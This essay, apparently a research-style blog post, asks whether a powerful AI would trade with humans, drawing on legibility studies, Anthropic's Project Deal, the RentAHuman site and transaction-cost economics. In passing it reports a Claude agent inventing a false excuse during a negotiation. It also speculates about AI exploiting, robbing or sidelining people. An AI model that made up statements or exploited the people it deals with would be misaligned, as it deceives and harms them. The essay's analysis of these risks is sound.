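Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu Temple in Bali steal things they can't eat from visitors and return them for food, as Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) describe in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022) notes that the monkey keeps the stolen object until the owner or somebody else offers food. The monkey can accept the offer or keep waiting, and neither side has to promise anything because the swap happens on the spot.

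A commenter called Robin cited these monkeys as evidence that trade requires only communication. But the exchange is a ransom, and the visitors would have been better off if the monkeys had left them alone. The monkeys can bargain because they have taken something that people want back and can't easily recover by force.

Ants have worked for people too. Citrus growers in southern China have long put nests of weaver ants in their trees, where the ants eat insect pests, and laid bamboo strips between the trees as bridges. Grace dates the use of ants in pest control to about 400 AD. The growers noticed that the ants already ate pests and moved them to where that was useful, so they got one of the services on Grace's list without communicating or making a deal with the ants. Their usefulness protects the colony for as long as the grower has no cheaper way to kill pests.

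People can even send ants a few messages. Poison bait works by signaling to ants that the poison is food. A householder who learned to communicate more could offer them honey in the garden, or could deceive them more effectively.

### Useful, watched and owned

A dairy farmer doesn't bargain with the cows, and decides when they breed and when they die. Yet the farmer knows what they eat, how much milk they give and when one is ill, and their milk is worth more than their feed. By those standards, cows are in a far better position than ants.

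Robin suggested that all domestication is arguably a trade, and Lorenzo Buonanno brought up farmed animals and bees in reply. Robin answered that an exploitative exchange is still a trade, and that people had in effect traded with the genomes of domestic animals, multiplying them even where the individual animals live worse as a result. But a hen in a crowded shed does not benefit from there being many other hens. If an AI bred humans in enormous numbers under similar conditions, few people would call that a good trade for humanity.

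The hen cannot refuse, so its owner only has to feed it enough to keep it laying. Of Grace's $5, $3 keeps the ants alive and the other $2 is needed to persuade them to stop foraging for themselves. An owner who could confine the colony would save the $2, and could then save part of the $3 by breeding smaller ants.

Honeybees are a partial exception because a colony can swarm and leave, but beekeepers manage their hives to prevent this. They also take the honey at the end of the summer and replace it with syrup. Dogs and cats get something like small bargains, such as a treat for leaving deer droppings alone, but their owners set the terms and can change them at will.

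None of these animals can talk, so Grace could reply that they have the same handicap as ants. But that reply doesn't work for Buonanno's remaining example, slaves, who could talk and whose owners understood them. The owners used that understanding to give orders rather than trade, because the slaves couldn't leave. A farmer who could talk to hens would probably also use the ability to get more eggs from them.

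## How well AI systems understand and deal with people

Grace argues that ants miss out on paid work because nobody can explain the job to them. People and AI systems can communicate, because language models learned from an enormous body of human writing, including contracts, price lists, love letters and customer complaints. The models can predict how people will respond to a message and can ask what somebody wants when it is unclear. They already bargain with people and on their behalf.

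The strongest form of the reply to the ant comparison is that AI systems may understand humans better than many human traders have understood each other. Merchants have traded for centuries with people whose language they barely spoke. An AI system trained on human laws, letters and cookbooks should be able to trade with humans too, and a more capable system should do so more easily. Of the four conditions for trade to keep humans safe, mutual understanding looks like the easiest to meet.

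But legibility covers a seller's wants, abilities and reliability, which are not equally easy to judge. A price list shows what a plumber charges, and a certificate shows something about the plumber's skill, but neither shows whether the plumber will turn up as agreed. Researchers have tested how well models predict people's answers and choices much more thoroughly than how well models judge skill or reliability.

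### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 experiments in which researchers had shown different messages to different groups of Americans and compared the groups' answers. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 people. The team described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked it how each would answer after reading a given message. They then compared the predicted answers across groups to estimate each message's effect.

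GPT-4's predictions of social science experiments followed the real effects closely and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper with a slightly different set of results, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared anywhere before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. On a second set of 15 very large studies, its correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

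GPT-4 was better at ranking messages than at judging how much difference they made. Bickley, an economics academic at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that its predicted effects were about twice the real size. A buyer that relied on GPT-4 would often know which of two offers people preferred, but would expect the better offer to win over about twice as many extra people as it did. Training on human decisions may fix this. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used data from 78 social science experiments to train and test a model called Chiron. They report 82% to 94% less error in estimating the size of effects.

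All these results concern averages over many people. A seller is usually one person, and models are much worse at predicting one person.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of individual Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and money. They then ran 19 new studies, measuring 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers, taken as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated a correlation, which measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

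| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts, such as age, income and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

People spent nearly two and a half hours on average answering the questions, yet their answers made the model's predictions hardly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. The answers did help the model distinguish between people, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between them. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Models released since may do better.

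Two of the errors would matter to an employer. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the people they stood for did not, so an employer relying on them would overestimate how much people know. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. If later models have the same bias, they will be less accurate about poor people, who may need a deal most.

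A dominant agent that bought from millions of people could set a workable price from averages alone, and its errors would fall mostly on people with unusual needs. An agent that wants to deal with one particular person can ask them what they want instead of predicting it.

### Ten minutes of questions

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested how well AI agents could act for people after asking them what they wanted. *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes the test, a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each volunteer got a budget of $100. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave (one asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck).

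The agents then posted offers on Slack, the company's messaging system, and haggled in ordinary language. They didn't check with their humans before closing a deal. They made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or roughly $22 each. The employees then met to hand over the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

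One man's agent worked out his taste remarkably well from a short interview, but it missed that he already owned the exact model of snowboard it bought him. Another agent arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. During the negotiation, it apologized for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Claude had made this up, which shows that an agent can speak a person's language fluently and still say false things.

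Project Deal is good evidence that AI agents can find out what people want and turn it into agreements, but much weaker evidence about dealings between strangers. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that made the agents, and they would see each other again at the office. Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would go ahead, so the agents never had to judge who would keep a bargain. No agent had a use of its own for what the humans owned, except one that chose 19 ping-pong balls after its human told it to buy itself a gift.

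### People for hire

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people they have never met. Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that people list their location, skills and hourly rate on the site. An agent can search these profiles directly through software, then either write to someone or post a job, which the site calls a bounty. Most jobs have to be done in person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on a legal news site, gives examples such as checking that a shop address exists, or finding and watering a tree that looks thirsty.

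A buyer can learn from a form what people charge and what they claim they can do. To handle reliability, the site holds the payment until the buyer approves proof that the worker did the job, so nobody has to predict whether the worker is honest.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined how much proof buyers ask for. On 31 May 2026, YeckehZaare collected every listing that searches of RentAHuman and a smaller rival returned. Excluding promotions, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything left 779 listings. Of these, 37.1% asked for a photo, 30.9% for proof of the worker's identity, and 19.4% for work, availability or evidence on several occasions.

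A photo of a wet tree is better evidence than a forecast of the worker's character. But the worker has to take the photo and the buyer has to check it, which is a noticeable part of the effort on a job that pays $10.

The site has had no trouble attracting workers. It reported about 539,000 within two weeks, more than 590,000 by March and more than 776,000 by July. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has since shown a count of more than 787,000 profiles, but doesn't give the number of open jobs. In March, Becher reported 11,300 active bounties, or about one for every 52 workers, and one of the founders said the site had filled more than 5,500 jobs. A Wired journalist had found no work there even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour.

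The number of bounties probably overstates the number of separate jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, for instance to follow a social media account, and the 303 listings had places for 12,049 workers in total. The site's home page also showed 12,049 bounties that day, so that figure was probably the number of places.

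The number of sign-ups also overstates the supply of workers. Joining is free, and a JURIST commentator joined mostly out of curiosity. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, or about four for each place, far fewer than the 45 sign-ups for each place. Still, half of the listings had at least 29 applicants.

Many of the buyers are also human. In YeckehZaare's audit, the sites labelled 676 of the 779 listings as human, 72 as from agents or bots, and 31 as "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. But the labels may miss some agents. In February, 99 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, and the site labelled all 99 as human. People can use those channels too, so the share of jobs that AI agents post on their own initiative is unknown.

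YeckehZaare warns that the sample is not random and that listings are not completed jobs. Buyers had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Two competing markets had even fewer. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

Hundreds of thousands of people had overcome the ants' problem by making themselves easy to find and instruct, but there was still little demand for them. Demand might grow, because the site is less than a year old and has had trouble with scams and payment errors, and because agents may need more in-person help as they take on longer projects. Agents may also need less help as robots improve. In either case, demand depends on what the buyer can't get more cheaply elsewhere, and being easy to understand doesn't change that.

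The JURIST commentary's author signed up from Iran but couldn't apply. Registration ended with a notice that bounties were not available in that country. The site could exclude Iranians only because it had asked people where they were.

### What the stronger side gains from understanding

If legibility makes it easier to deal with people, it also makes it easier to gain an advantage over them. Project Deal offers a small example. Anthropic ran the office market four times at once, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Nobody outside the research team knew about the difference until the end.

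For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on the prices it got, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up the difference that way.

They didn't seem to notice it either. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that neither side had done badly. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06.

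The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence that people failed to notice it. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but in a group this small, a real preference for Opus could also produce such a split. The price estimates come from completed deals, so they exaggerate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

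The experiment also did not isolate understanding from other kinds of bargaining skill. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Much of that gap came from the opening prices. But the agents also gave away information that a shrewd opponent could use. The cowboy's agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. The owner of the folding bike, represented by another Opus agent, then asked for $75, and they settled on $65.

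The widget example can show what such information is worth. Any price between 1 and 4 widgets for the person's 2 gadgets benefits both sides. Suppose the machine makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and estimates that the person is equally likely to accept 1 widget or to hold out for 2, perhaps because another customer has offered that much. If the machine offers 2, the person accepts either way and the machine gains 2. If it offers 1, it gains 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5. So it offers 2, and a person who would have accepted 1 gets an extra widget.

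A person who would accept barely more than 1 widget gets an extra widget only because the machine can't tell which kind of person it faces. Once it can tell, it offers that person barely more than 1.

Understanding can also save a deal. Suppose the other customer has offered 3.5 widgets instead of 2. A machine that doesn't know whether this customer exists does better by offering 1, for an average gain of 1.5, than by offering 3.5, for a certain gain of 0.5. A person with the better offer would turn down the 1, and both would miss a trade that could have benefited them. A machine that knew about the other customer would offer slightly more than 3.5, and the trade would go ahead. Legibility therefore does produce more deals, as argued in the reply to the ant comparison, but here the machine keeps nearly all of the additional gain.

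A party that can predict people's choices can also try to change them. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley notes that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set. In a negotiation, a party could use the same skill to find the wording that gets a person to accept less.

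In all these cases the stronger side is still trading. The political scientist James C. Scott was more interested in what legibility does for a party that can take what it wants without trading. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how little early modern states knew about their subjects. Villages measured land and grain in their own units, many people had no fixed surname, and often only the neighbours knew who farmed which field. Officials who wanted taxes or soldiers had to rely on local people, who had good reasons to understate what the village could provide.

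States made villagers easier to understand by introducing censuses, land registers, standard measures and permanent surnames. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from an official catalogue, partly to make taxes easier to collect. An official with a register of households could tax or conscript each one directly and had less need to bargain with the village. Villagers lost some of the safety they had when outsiders found them hard to understand, even though they were no weaker in other respects.

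Scott thought legibility could help people as well as harm them, since a state needs to know where people live to vaccinate them or pay them a pension. One of his examples is a map that the Amsterdam statistics office produced in 1941, during the German occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. He observed that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them as easily as to deport them.

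An AI system that knows what people want, whom they would call for help and how they would react to a threat can make them better offers, but the same knowledge lets it rob or displace them with less effort. Which it does depends on what it wants and what would stop it. This is the main weakness in the reply to the ant comparison.

People have sometimes protected themselves by becoming harder to assess, though they usually lost something by doing so. Scott reports that when France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants built homes with fewer of them, and their health suffered. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he argued that early states depended on cereals because grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, when a tax collector can see it and take it. Farmers could leave cassava in the soil until the collector had gone.

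It is harder to hide from AI systems that have already learned from what people wrote. The weaker side could instead ask to know more about the stronger, much as citizens can read the tax code that applies to them. RentAHuman's workers know even less than that about their buyers. Some send photos and proof of identity without any reliable way to tell whether the buyer is a person or a machine.

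## How the cost of a deal can exceed the gain

To trade, two sides have to find out what each wants, meet, settle terms and make sure that each keeps to the bargain. In the widget example, the machine gains so little from an hour of a person's time that spending a few seconds of its own time on this work can cancel the gain.

### What goes into a deal

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices coordinate production so well, and why an employer gives orders to staff instead of buying each piece of work on the market. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for pay. Coase called these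 costs "marketing costs" in 1937, as Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) notes, and the term "transaction costs" came later.

Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, sorted these costs by the stage at which they arise: first search and information, then bargaining and decision, and finally policing and enforcement. Dahlman thought they all resulted from ignorance. People spend resources on a deal because they don't know who is available to trade, what terms the other side would accept, or whether it will cheat.

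An AI that understands people well should have less to find out before trading with them, which is encouraging for anyone who expects AI to trade with humans. But a dominant agent still has to bear the cost of moving goods, which Dahlman treated as an ordinary cost of production, and it has to explain the job even to a worker it understands perfectly.

One of Dahlman's examples is a laundry next to a steel mill whose smoke dirties the washing. If reaching and policing an agreement with the mill would cost the laundry more than clean air is worth to it, the laundry puts up with the smoke. Dahlman argued that economists cannot justify calling this a market failure unless they can show that somebody else, such as the government, could solve the problem at a lower cost. His argument concerns total wealth, and the laundry still bears all the damage from the smoke. A weaker party is often in the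 same position when a dominant agent does not find it worth dealing with.

### An hour of work for 10.8 seconds

The machine in the widget example makes 1,000 widgets or 500 gadgets an hour, so a widget takes it 3.6 seconds and a gadget 7.2. When a person works for an hour and hands over 2 gadgets, the machine saves 14.4 seconds. It has to give at least 1 widget in return, because the person could have made one in that hour. Making that widget takes 3.6 seconds, so the machine gains at most 10.8 seconds from an hour of human work.

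Everything else the machine does for the deal has to fit into those 10.8 seconds. It has to tell the person which gadgets to make, take delivery, check them and sort out any mistakes. If this takes 11 seconds, there is no deal because the machine does better by making its own gadgets, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in them and neither side's opportunity costs have changed.

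Suppose instead that the handling takes 3 seconds for each hour of human work, which saves the machine 7.8 seconds. Suppose also that the machine first spends an hour, or 3,600 seconds, finding the person, agreeing terms and explaining the job. It spends this hour once per partner, however much they go on to trade. At 7.8 seconds saved per hour of human work, the machine needs about 462 hours of that work to recover the time. That is between 11 and 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, so if the person leaves after two months, the machine has lost time overall.

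In general, let *g* be what the machine gains from an hour of human work before any overhead, *h* the handling that hour requires, *F* the set-up cost and *n* the number of hours the person will work. The deal is worth making only if

*n* × (*g* − *h*) > *F*

As *h* gets close to *g*, the number of hours needed rises steeply, and if *h* is as large as *g*, no number is enough. With 10 seconds of handling instead of 3, the machine would need 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

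These figures overstate the deal's value to the machine, because they assume it gets the whole gain. At one widget per gadget, the rate in the original swap, the machine gives 2 widgets for the 2 gadgets and gains only 7.2 seconds. After 3 seconds of handling it keeps 4.2 seconds, and it needs about 857 hours to recover the set-up cost. If handling took 8 seconds, the machine would not trade at that rate, even though the two sides' combined gain is worth 10.8 seconds. *Transaction Costs* (2020) describes the general problem. Each party has to spend something before the bargaining starts, so a party with high costs that expects a small share won't begin, and the whole gain is lost. The person could save the trade by asking for less, but only if the machine hears the offer before it gives up.

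Who does the set-up work also matters a great deal. An hour of the machine's time could have produced 1,000 widgets, and an hour of the person's time only one. Suppose 100 hours of training and form-filling by the person could replace the machine's hour of set-up. Compensating the person for those hours would take at least 100 widgets, which the machine could make in 360 seconds. It would recover that time after about 46 hours of gadget-making instead of 462. A dominant agent that values its own time will push as much of the overhead as it can onto the weaker party, much as buyers on RentAHuman leave workers to prove that they did the job.

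The person then has to trust the machine to pay for the training. Once they have spent the 100 hours, they will still make gadgets for 1 widget an hour, since that is what they could earn alone, so the machine no longer has any reason to pay for the training. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A person who expects this, and knows that nobody can hold the machine to a promise, won't train, so the weaker party turns down a deal that could have benefited both.

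### When the machine gets faster

If the machine becomes 100 times faster at both goods, a widget takes it 0.036 seconds and a gadget 0.072. The person's 2 gadgets save it 0.144 seconds, and making the widget it gives in return takes 0.036, so an hour of the person's work saves it at most 0.108 seconds. Three seconds of handling used to be less than the time saved, but is now almost 28 times as much. The gain is still 3 widgets, but the machine could now make 83 widgets in those three seconds, up from less than one.

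If a machine speeds up at everything except dealing with people, as in these figures, a fast enough machine would never deal with them. But if the 3 seconds of handling consist of the machine's own thinking, such as writing instructions and inspecting gadgets, they should shrink too. Handling then takes 0.03 seconds and set-up takes 36, so the machine needs about 462 hours of human work to make up for the set-up time, the same as before it sped up.

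The problem is overhead that doesn't speed up. Suppose the machine spends 2.9 of the 3 seconds thinking and the other 0.1 opening a hatch to take in a delivery. After the speed-up, the thinking takes 0.029 seconds, but opening the hatch still takes 0.1.

| | Gain before handling (seconds) | Handling (seconds) | What the machine keeps (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 10.8 | 3 | 7.8 |
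| 100 times faster, handling unchanged | 0.108 | 3 | a loss of 2.892 |
| 100 times faster, handling also 100 times faster | 0.108 | 0.03 | 0.078 |
| 100 times faster, except for the hatch | 0.108 | 0.129 | a loss of 0.021 |

A tenth of a second that hardly mattered to the original machine is enough to end the trade with the faster one.

Mistakes can also cancel the gain. Suppose one hour of human work in every thousand contains a fault that takes the machine three hours to fix. Three hours is 10,800 seconds, so the expected loss is 10.8 seconds for each hour of work, which wipes out the entire gain. If the repair requires only the machine's own thinking, a faster machine can tolerate the same rate of faults. But suppose the fault puts out a furnace that takes three hours to reheat, and the machine can make nothing in the meantime. A machine 100 times faster could then tolerate only one such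 fault in 100,000 hours. Few people are that reliable, though better tools or a second worker to check the gadgets might get them closer.

### Waiting for slow humans

The 2010 LessWrong reply about transaction costs emphasized the time spent waiting for slow-thinking humans. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on AI agents in markets, contrasts human decisions, which take minutes to days, with the responses of AI agents, which can take milliseconds. An agent that takes 10 milliseconds per decision could make 60,000 decisions in the time a person spends ten minutes on one.

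But an agent loses those 60,000 decisions only if it stops to wait. *Beyond the Sum* also lists taking part in many market interactions at once as a feature of AI agents. In the widget example, the machine keeps making widgets during the hour the person takes to make 2 gadgets, and the 10.8-second gain already accounts for this.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that human negotiators want to finish because their time and attention are scarce. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start early and keep many negotiations open for months. In the paper's example, an agent begins bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

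Waiting is wasteful when it leaves something valuable idle. The machine can order gadgets ahead of time if it knows it will need them, but it can't collect answers to questions that haven't come up yet, such as whether a person approves of a plan it hasn't finished. Suppose a project raises 1,000 questions and people take a day to answer each one. The machine waits one day if it can put each question to a different person at the start, but nearly three years if each question depends on the previous answer. It can work on other projects in the meantime, but if it wants this one finished, it has a strong reason to leave people out.

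Handling many conversations at once can also cause problems, as it seems to have done for some shopping agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiment, though newer systems may do better. On the whole, the reply refutes the claim that human slowness makes trade unprofitable in general, but not the narrower claim that it does so in long chains of decisions where each must wait for the one before.

### Melting icebergs and entry fees

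Economists often represent the cost of shipping with Paul Samuelson's image of an iceberg that partly melts on the way. To deliver one unit, the seller has to send more than one, because a constant share of every shipment is lost.

Iceberg costs, where some of the goods are lost on the way, can be very high without ending the widget trade. The machine still gains as long as more than a quarter of the person's gadgets arrive, because half a gadget saves it the 3.6 seconds it spends on the person's widget. This holds for one hour of work or a million, and it still holds when the machine becomes 100 times faster. Such a cost may rule out a particular trade, but not because the partner is small.

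A fixed cost can exceed the gain from a small deal. A bank that spends $10,000 vetting a new customer spends 1% of the value of a $1 million deal, but ten times the value of a $1,000 deal. Dahlman adds that traders have some choice over fixed costs, since they can pick an arrangement that takes less setup. Someone who needs one gadget can buy it at a stall instead of negotiating a supply contract. But arrangements that take little setup tend to suit simple goods that the buyer can judge on the spot.

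*Estimating Trade Flows* (Helpman, Melitz and Rubinstein, 2008) includes both kinds of cost in a model of trade between countries. To sell at home, a firm pays only to make its product. To sell abroad, it also loses part of each shipment in transit (the iceberg cost) and pays a fixed cost for each country it serves. More productive firms earn more from a given foreign market, and every firm earns more from a larger market. If even the most productive firm in a country can't earn enough to cover the fixed cost of serving some destination, the country exports nothing there. With iceberg costs alone, the model would predict some trade between every pair of countries.

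The real figures contain a great many zeros. There are 12,403 possible pairs among the 158 countries in the data, which run from 1970 to 1997. Close to half of the pairs either did not trade at all or traded in only one direction. (The paper's introduction instead describes about half as not trading with each other in either direction, so its two descriptions don't quite match.)

The absence of trade between some countries fits the fixed-cost explanation but doesn't prove it, since some governments forbid trade with each other and some countries make nothing the other wants. A country with other customers can also manage without one trading partner, but a weaker party that faces a single dominant agent may have no other customers.

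The pattern is similar among firms. *Firms in International Trade* (Bernard, Jensen and colleagues, 2007) reports that only 4% of the 5.5 million firms in the United States exported anything in 2000. The top tenth of those exporters, about 22,000 firms, accounted for 96% of all exports. Many of the firms that didn't export, such as hairdressers, had nothing to ship. But even in manufacturing, mining and farming, only 15% of firms exported.

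Exporters are more productive than other firms, and nearly every study finds that they were already more productive before they began to export. Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign that entering a foreign market has a cost that only the best firms can recover. They cite an estimate that puts this cost at more than $300,000 for Colombian manufacturing plants between 1981 and 1991. A plant that makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of foreign sales would need $3 million of them to recover $300,000.

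### The banks that left the Pacific

An exporter pays its own cost of entering a foreign market and decides whether to enter. But in correspondent banking, as in the widget example, the stronger party bears much of the cost and decides whether the relationship is worth keeping.

A correspondent bank holds deposits for a bank in another country and makes payments on its behalf. Without one, a bank in Tonga can't easily pay a foreign supplier in dollars or receive the money that Tongans abroad send home. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), the number of active correspondents in the region fell by about 60% between 2011 and 2022, almost twice the fall worldwide. The Bank for International Settlements' *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* explains the usual measure, which counts the banks that exchange payment messages between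 each pair of countries. It doesn't show how much money moves. The latest official account, the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026), describes the remaining links as "unsustainably low" and warns that this puts the whole Pacific financial system at risk.

The World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024) gives two main reasons for the withdrawal. Supervisors now enforce the rules against money laundering more strictly, and the island economies are too small to make the business profitable. Tuvalu has 11,300 people, and Fiji, the largest of the eight countries in the project, has 930,000. A foreign bank has to learn a country's laws and vet its banks whether it handles a thousand payments or a million.

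The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) cites a study for the islands' governments, which found that lack of scale had more to do with the withdrawals than compliance did. But the two explanations overlap, because a compliance cost that is minor in a large market can exceed all the revenue in a small one.

Australia's financial intelligence agency studied money transfers from Australia to the islands in 2017 and concluded that the overall risk of money laundering and terrorist financing was low. But assessors who visited six Pacific countries between 2018 and 2023 rated none of them better than moderately effective at supervising banks or at making them take precautions. A foreign bank that can't rely on local supervisors has to do more checking itself. It also faces fines and a damaged reputation if an illicit transfer gets through, and a single fine could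 exceed many years of income from a country the size of Tuvalu.

A large bank gives up only a little revenue by leaving, but money from abroad equals 43% of Tonga's national income, and a bank that loses its correspondent typically needs six to nine months to find another. The large banks left because they had better uses for their compliance staff, not because they meant the islands any harm or wanted anything the islands had.

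In August 2024 the World Bank approved a project to keep the banking links open. It now covers seven countries and has $68 million in funding. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said the first phase would subsidize the service, but "we have to get past the subsidy to a business rationale for it", according to Reuters' *World Bank approves $68 million cross-border bank lifeline for remote Pacific Islands* (2024). The project will pay a stand-by bank to serve countries that lose their last link in a major currency. The Pacific Islands Forum received four bids and planned to sign a contract by June 2026.

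### If AI makes every deal cheaper

Much of this evidence comes from when people did the searching, haggling and checking. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost, and that deals too small to be worth anyone's time would then become worthwhile. An AI system that could read Tuvalu's banking regulations in a minute and screen every payment might make the country a profitable customer.

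The argument also applies to the widget-maker. If the widget-maker has an AI agent too, the machine can negotiate with that agent at machine speed and leave it to explain the job to the widget-maker, so human slowness no longer holds up the negotiation. This is a good reason to doubt that talking and paperwork will keep people out of trade with AI.

Some costs would remain. The person's agent can't open the hatch any faster or guarantee that every gadget works. A bank with perfect software would still pay the fine if it let the wrong payment through, so it might still avoid small customers unless supervisors also came to trust the software.

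Making messages easier to send can also create new costs. When AI lets people write a tailored job application in seconds, employers receive far more applications and have to spend more on sorting them. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond by restoring barriers to access, such as a charge for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets their owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. A small fee for each message hardly affects a large seller, but it could keep out someone with two gadgets to sell.

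Many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare, but the differences largely persisted. The same authors suggest one possible reason: people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so each minute of searching cost them more. The faster machine has the same problem, since it gives up 100 times as many widgets for every second it spends on something it can't speed up.

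Lower transaction costs can also end the machine's trade with the person, because they make it easier for the machine to deal with others. The machine will pay the equivalent of 4 widgets for the person's 2 gadgets only because making them itself would mean giving up 4 widgets. Suppose lower transaction costs let it buy gadgets from another machine at 1.5 widgets each. The person's 2 gadgets are then worth only 3 widgets, and an hour of human work is worth at most 7.2 seconds instead of 10.8. If handling the person still takes 8 seconds, the machine no longer gains from the trade.

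International trade offers a rough precedent. It grew by 7.5% a year on average between 1970 and 1997, but Helpman and colleagues found that most of the growth was between countries that had already traded in both directions in 1970. By the end of the period, those pairs traded about 35 times as much on average as other pairs. Lowering the cost of deals may therefore benefit existing partners much more than it brings in new ones. But cheaper freight and lower tariffs cut costs that rise in proportion to the amount traded, while AI might cut the fixed costs that keep small partners out.

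Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside. Their agents work for people, so there is always a human customer. They say the overall effect on welfare is still an open empirical question. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) is similarly cautious because the technology could help people widely or enrich whoever controls the system, depending on the institutions in place.

### One contract for a thousand people

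Set-up time is less of an obstacle when it is spread over many people. Suppose that of the 3,600 seconds the original machine spends on set-up, 3,500 go into designing the job, the contract and the tests for faulty gadgets, and only 100 into the particular person. If the machine uses the same design for 1,000 people, it spends 103.5 seconds on set-up for each. It recovers that time after about 13 hours of work per person instead of 462.

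Coase thought that several devices reduced but did not eliminate the cost of using the market. Specialists can sell information about prices, a produce exchange can standardize its contracts, and one long contract can replace many short ones.

An intermediary can help even more in the widget example. Suppose a human foreman spends one hour on instructions and checks for every ten hours of gadget-making. The foreman could also make a widget an hour, so the machine has to pay the foreman 1 widget an hour. Making that payment takes the original machine 0.36 seconds for each hour of gadget-making, compared with the 3 seconds it spends on handling. It takes the faster machine only 0.0036 seconds, because that machine makes each widget more quickly. Paying people to work on the deal therefore takes less of the machine's time as the machine speeds up, even if the people work no faster.

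A foreman could even solve the problem of the hatch by combining the gadgets from 1,000 hours of work into one delivery. The 0.1-second pause would then add only 0.0001 seconds per hour of work. Even if the machine still spends 0.029 seconds thinking about each hour, it keeps about 0.08 seconds of its 0.108-second gain, so a trade that was not worth making with one person becomes worth making with a thousand.

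*Risk Dynamics in Trade Networks* (2014) describes how a group of traders can act as a single "meta-agent" whose dealings with the rest of the network can benefit all of them. How traders form groups affects how much of the total gain they keep and how much they lose to transaction costs.

Pacific countries are considering something similar. Tuvalu and Kiribati may have too few payments to attract an international bank, but the World Bank expects much more interest if they pool their payments with Fiji, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu and Solomon Islands, and eventually Papua New Guinea. The proposed Pacific Payments Mechanism would give banks across the region common standards and shared services.

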